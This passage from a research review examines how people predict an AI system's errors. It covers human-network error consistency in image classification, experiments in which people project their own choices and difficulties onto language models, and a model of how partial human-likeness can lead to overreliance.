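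$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, p)}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *m* is 1 if the model is right about a picture and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the share of people who are right about it. A high κ therefore means that the model fails on the pictures that many people find difficult. The correlation between *m* and *p* was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.53 for SigLIP, a more accurate model with less human-like errors. If individuals feel unsure about the pictures on which people often err, their doubt would be a good warning for the former and a weaker one for the latter. Nobody asked the ten people how sure they were, however, and people can be confidently wrong, especially when a picture contains a false lead.

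Muttenthaler and colleagues measured people's uncertainty by their response times, since people usually take longer when they are unsure. They compared these times with each network's uncertainty, which is high when it rates the three pictures in a triplet as about equally similar. For pictures from broadly different categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original networks and about 0.5 for the adjusted ones. Alignment training thus made the networks more likely to be uncertain about the same choices as people. This does not establish that people hesitate more on the choices a network gets wrong, because the choices it is uncertain about are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

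People can evidently tell which pictures are hard for a network without any explanation or feedback. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) asked nine participants to predict failures on 149 pairs of ImageNet pictures. In each pair, every network in a varied set had classified one picture correctly and the other incorrectly. Participants chose the easier picture 81% of the time, and even the least successful participant was right on 72% of the pairs.

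They may have had no doubt about what the pictures showed. In a follow-up, eight people rated 300 pictures. Networks were right about 64% of the time when a picture had a clear main category and 37% when it did not. They were right 61% of the time when the objects appeared normally and 34% when the presentation was very odd. A person may recognize everything on a cluttered desk and still suspect that the network will name the wrong object. This doubt is more useful than Dan's because it also helps the person predict errors they would not make themselves.

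The 81% figure overstates how well people would predict failures in practice. The pairs contained only extreme cases, and participants knew that exactly one picture in each pair was hard. Only 46% of ImageNet pictures were easy for nearly all of 11 very different networks, and 11.5% were hard for nearly all. On the remaining 42.5%, some networks succeeded and others failed. When Meding and colleagues compared networks on these pictures alone, the consistency between the networks' errors fell sharply and in many cases approached zero.

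People cannot tell from a general sense of difficulty which of two networks will fail on such a picture. These are also the only pictures on which a harmonized network's errors could differ much from an ordinary network's. To test whether harmonization makes people's doubt a better predictor of a network's errors, researchers could ask people to say what each of these pictures shows and rate how sure they are, then compare the ratings with both networks' errors.

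## Studies of people who expect an AI system to behave as they would

Someone who oversees an AI system has to decide which of its answers to check. If they expect it to behave as they would, they will check the cases they find hard and accept the rest. This works if the system resembles a person in every way that matters, but if it is human-like in only some respects, the expectation may be right about some kinds of cases and badly wrong about others.

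Most research on this expectation concerns language models, so it applies to image classifiers only by analogy. In these experiments, people often expected the systems to make the choices a person would make and to struggle with what a person finds difficult, but the systems did neither. In one study that used pictures, a model's wrong labels led people to make more mistakes.

### Forecasting choices that have no right answer

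The experiments on belief projection in image classification did not show whether people expected the model to decide as they would or to answer correctly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) largely avoided this problem by using decisions that depend on a person's preferences. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine choices for small amounts of real money. They bet tokens at stated odds, named the sum that would make them wait longer for a payment, shared tokens with a stranger and played two strategic games.

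Participants then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot in the same problems and in one new problem. They read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to answer for a busy user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but participants did not know this.

The researchers measured how close the forecasts came to the model with relative prediction accuracy (RPA):

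$$\text{RPA} = 1 - \frac{|\bar{P} - \bar{Y}|}{|\bar{P} - \bar{Y}| + |\bar{P} - \bar{X}|}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average forecast, $\bar{Y}$ is the model's average choice and $\bar{X}$ is the participants' own average choice. A score of 1 means that the forecast matches the model, and a score of 0 means that it matches people. At 0.5, it is equally far from both. The scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Five of them were:

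| Problem | People's choice | Forecast for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | RPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 |
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |

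The measure ignores direction, so a score above 0 does not always mean people partly anticipated the model's behavior. In the betting problem, GPT-4o bet less than people did, but participants predicted it would bet more.

A forecast near the human average also does not prove projection, since someone with no idea might guess the middle of the scale. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guess would have been close to what people did. The first sharing problem is more informative, because a guess in the middle would have been nearly perfect (GPT-4o gave away almost exactly half of its tokens), but participants predicted 32.

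Differences between participants provide better evidence. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average in that problem typically predicted that the model would give 3 or 4 more than other participants did. The pattern, which He and colleagues call self-projection, held in all nine problems. Participants may have reused their own remembered answers, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because their generosity in the earlier problems also predicted their forecasts for the new sharing problem, which they had never faced themselves.

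In September 2025, another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants instead of an AI's. They projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, but their forecasts were much more accurate. When the task was to share 100 tokens, each group's average forecast was about 4 tokens higher than what the group itself gave. Forecasts were therefore off by 4 tokens for other people and 17 for GPT-4o. This supports the reasoning behind the alignment claim, because a similar degree of projection produced better forecasts when the target behaved more like the forecaster.

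However, a model can be human-like in one problem and not in the next. He and colleagues also gave the problems to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. It gave away 31 of 100 tokens, almost exactly what participants had forecast, but cooperated 93% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with a forecast of 51%. Someone who had seen it share tokens might reasonably have expected it to play the game as people do, and would have been wrong. Experience with AI did not seem to help, as people who used it at least two days a week were no more accurate about GPT-4o than the others.

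### Carrying human difficulty over to AI

When a task does have a right answer, the overseer needs to know where the system is likely to fail. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge a task's difficulty for an AI partly by its difficulty for people:

$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

Here $\delta_H$ is the task's difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its actual difficulty for the AI, and $\tilde{\delta}_A$ is how difficult people believe it is for the AI. The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 to 1.

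To test this, the study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. A version of ChatGPT from August 2023 answered 82% correctly. It failed on about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard, so difficulty for people did not predict its failures.

Participants solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that either ChatGPT or a random person had answered each one correctly. For the 911 people who judged ChatGPT, the estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. For the 222 who judged a random person, they fell from about 85% to 30%. Among those who judged a person, the most optimistic tenth gave estimates with nearly the same slope as the estimates for ChatGPT, so participants may have thought of ChatGPT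 as someone who is very good at mathematics. The gentler slope for ChatGPT therefore does not necessarily mean that people projected less.

Participants then saw one more result and revised an estimate. The published slopes imply that ChatGPT's success on a very hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. ChatGPT's failures on easy problems did not predict worse performance than its failures on hard ones, although revising estimates this way is sensible when judging a pupil.

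Another experiment is especially relevant to partial human-likeness because it varied how human the AI seemed without changing its answers. One group of 59 people worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. A second group of 58 worked with a "black box" that had no human features. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either the AI or a person and saw whether the answer was right. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems.

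At the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of the black-box group. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people who saw the human-like AI do well on hard problems concluded that it must be even better on easy ones. The mistake made little difference here, since using the AI for everything would yield about 13 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14 under the best policy. The black-box group's higher rate of choosing the best policy is also less certain than its lower rate of overuse. An earlier, larger sample showed only the lower overuse, possibly because many participants had not realized which problems were hard for people.

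People can also be more willing to try a system when its errors resemble human ones. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice, about 900 parents and expectant parents saw real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. One group saw answers that a person might give after a slight misunderstanding, and the other saw stranger answers that were equally useless. For example, someone who asked which car seat to buy might be told where to install it (the human-like error) or which baby food is best (the stranger one). Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second asked for a link to the chatbot, but only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second went on to use it. The chatbot's answers were mostly good, so the strange errors made people too pessimistic. If the chatbot had been poor, the human-like errors could have left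 people too trusting.

### Expecting abilities to rise and fall together

The human-like AI in the delegation experiment misled people partly because they treated mathematical ability as a single quantity. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined this assumption across topics. In the study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another player, either a person or an AI system. The AI's scores came from language models chosen to match the human players' accuracy on each topic. Two-thirds of participants learned the true scores after each set.

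Kelly and colleagues analysed the participants' estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, a score depends on *a* − *d*, where *a* is ability and *d* is difficulty. Here, *a* was the ability participants believed the other player had. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted better than one with a single general ability, so participants noticed some strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar.

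Feedback did not fully correct this. After the first round with the less accurate AI players, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been too low. By the end, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

The study also provides evidence against simple projection. Before any feedback, people expected an AI to beat their own score by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat it by 0.8 points. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they expected other people to do worse too, but hardly changed their estimate for the AI. This fits a simpler explanation, that people believe computers are usually right. Trivia may encourage this belief because people may assume that a computer can look up any fact, whereas a hard calculation seems likely to be hard for anyone.

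Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples in which someone estimated a language model's chance of answering one question, saw its response to another and could then revise the estimate. Most people kept their original estimate when the questions were paired at random. They revised it mainly when the two questions seemed related, and such inferences can make a more capable model less useful.

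Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three kinds of question. If they are equally common, the second model will get a third of them wrong, while the first will make no errors because its user gives it only arithmetic. The survey data suggested a similar problem with real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

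### Judging a picture after seeing the model's label

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied systems that answer the cases they are likely to get right and pass the others to a person. An ordinary classifier decided whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, and the system deferred to people when the classifier's score fell in an unreliable range.

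The researchers chose 80 of these deferred photographs so that the model was right on half of them. Each of the 198 participants judged 20 photographs in each of four conditions: with no message, with a note that the model had deferred, with the model's label, or with both the note and the label.

On the photographs the model got wrong, participants who saw only its label were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% on average in the other three conditions. In one of those three, participants also saw the wrong label but were told that the model had deferred, which may have offset some of the harm to their accuracy.

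Compared with no message, the model's label raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute this difference to people and the model finding many of the same photographs difficult. Without the label, people were right on about 66% of the photographs the model got right and 50% of those it got wrong. They already agreed with most of the correct labels, so those labels could correct fewer mistakes. The wrong labels more often appeared on photographs where people did no better than chance, and people followed the model more when they were unsure.

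The even mix of right and wrong labels makes the overall harm look larger than it would be in practice. If the effects of right and wrong labels stayed the same, showing labels would help on average when the model was right on more than about 63% of the photographs. The model was right on 58% of all the photographs the system deferred in testing, so showing labels would lower accuracy by less than one point.

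Nobody in this study predicted the model's answers, but the results help explain why predicting an error is different from catching one. There were only two labels, so when a person and the model were both wrong, they had chosen the same label. People who assumed the model would agree with them would therefore have predicted about half of its wrong labels, but they could not have caught those errors using their own judgment, because they had made the same mistake. They could catch the other half by trusting their own judgment, but some people gave up the right answer once they saw the model's label.

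People need a reason to doubt the label before they can catch an error, and the note that the model had deferred gave them one. People who saw only this note were right on 61.9% of all the photographs, compared with 58.4% for people who saw no message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people concentrate harder, but they do not expect the same pattern in every dataset or use of AI.

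### When partial human-likeness helps and when it misleads

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that making an AI more aligned can leave its user worse off. In a simplified version, the user can let the AI choose, study the problem at some cost or fall back on a default choice. The default has an average loss of 1. The AI's choice differs from the ideal one by a distance *b*, so its loss is *b*². A user who overestimates its human-likeness believes the distance is only *rb*, where *r* is less than 1, and therefore expects a loss of *r*²*b*². If *r* is 0.5 and studying the problem costs too much, the results are:

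| Distance *b* | Loss the user expects from the AI | Actual loss from the AI | User's decision | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 4.41 | Default | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | 3.61 | AI | 3.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.81 | AI | 0.81 |

Reducing the distance from 2.1 to 1.9 improves the AI but more than triples the user's loss, because the user starts to rely on it too soon. Relying on the AI is better than the default only when the distance is below 1. The danger is therefore at intermediate distances, where the AI is human-like enough for the user to rely on it but not enough for this to be better than the default. The calculation assumes that *r* stays the same and that the user doesn't learn from bad outcomes.

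The comparison of forecasts about GPT-4o with forecasts about other people offers the most support for human-like feature use in image classifiers, provided that using features this way also makes a network's labels more human-like. The parenting experiment suggests that people may also be less likely to abandon a good system if they can understand its mistakes.

Other findings suggest that human-like feature use could strengthen a mistaken expectation that a model will behave as people would. A saliency map that highlights a fox's face might, like the name Morgan, encourage people to expect human strengths and weaknesses whether or not the network has them. The trivia study suggests that experience might not fully correct this expectation. The Serengeti study shows that people can follow a wrong label when they are unsure, but it used an ordinary classifier and did not vary how human-like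 it was.

Language models are only a loose analogy for vision models. People usually recognize objects without effort, so they may have less sense of difficulty to project onto a model than when they solve a mathematics problem. A human name is also a much more obvious cue than a network's use of the same image regions as humans, which people can't see without a map.

A false expectation could do the most harm on unfamiliar images. A harmonized network that is highly aligned with people on ImageNet photographs may not remain human-like on a picture of a foggy road or a night-time picture from a camera trap. People who learned to trust their expectations on ordinary photographs might still trust them on these images. An experiment that tested people only on ImageNet pictures could therefore find the benefit of alignment without detecting this harm.
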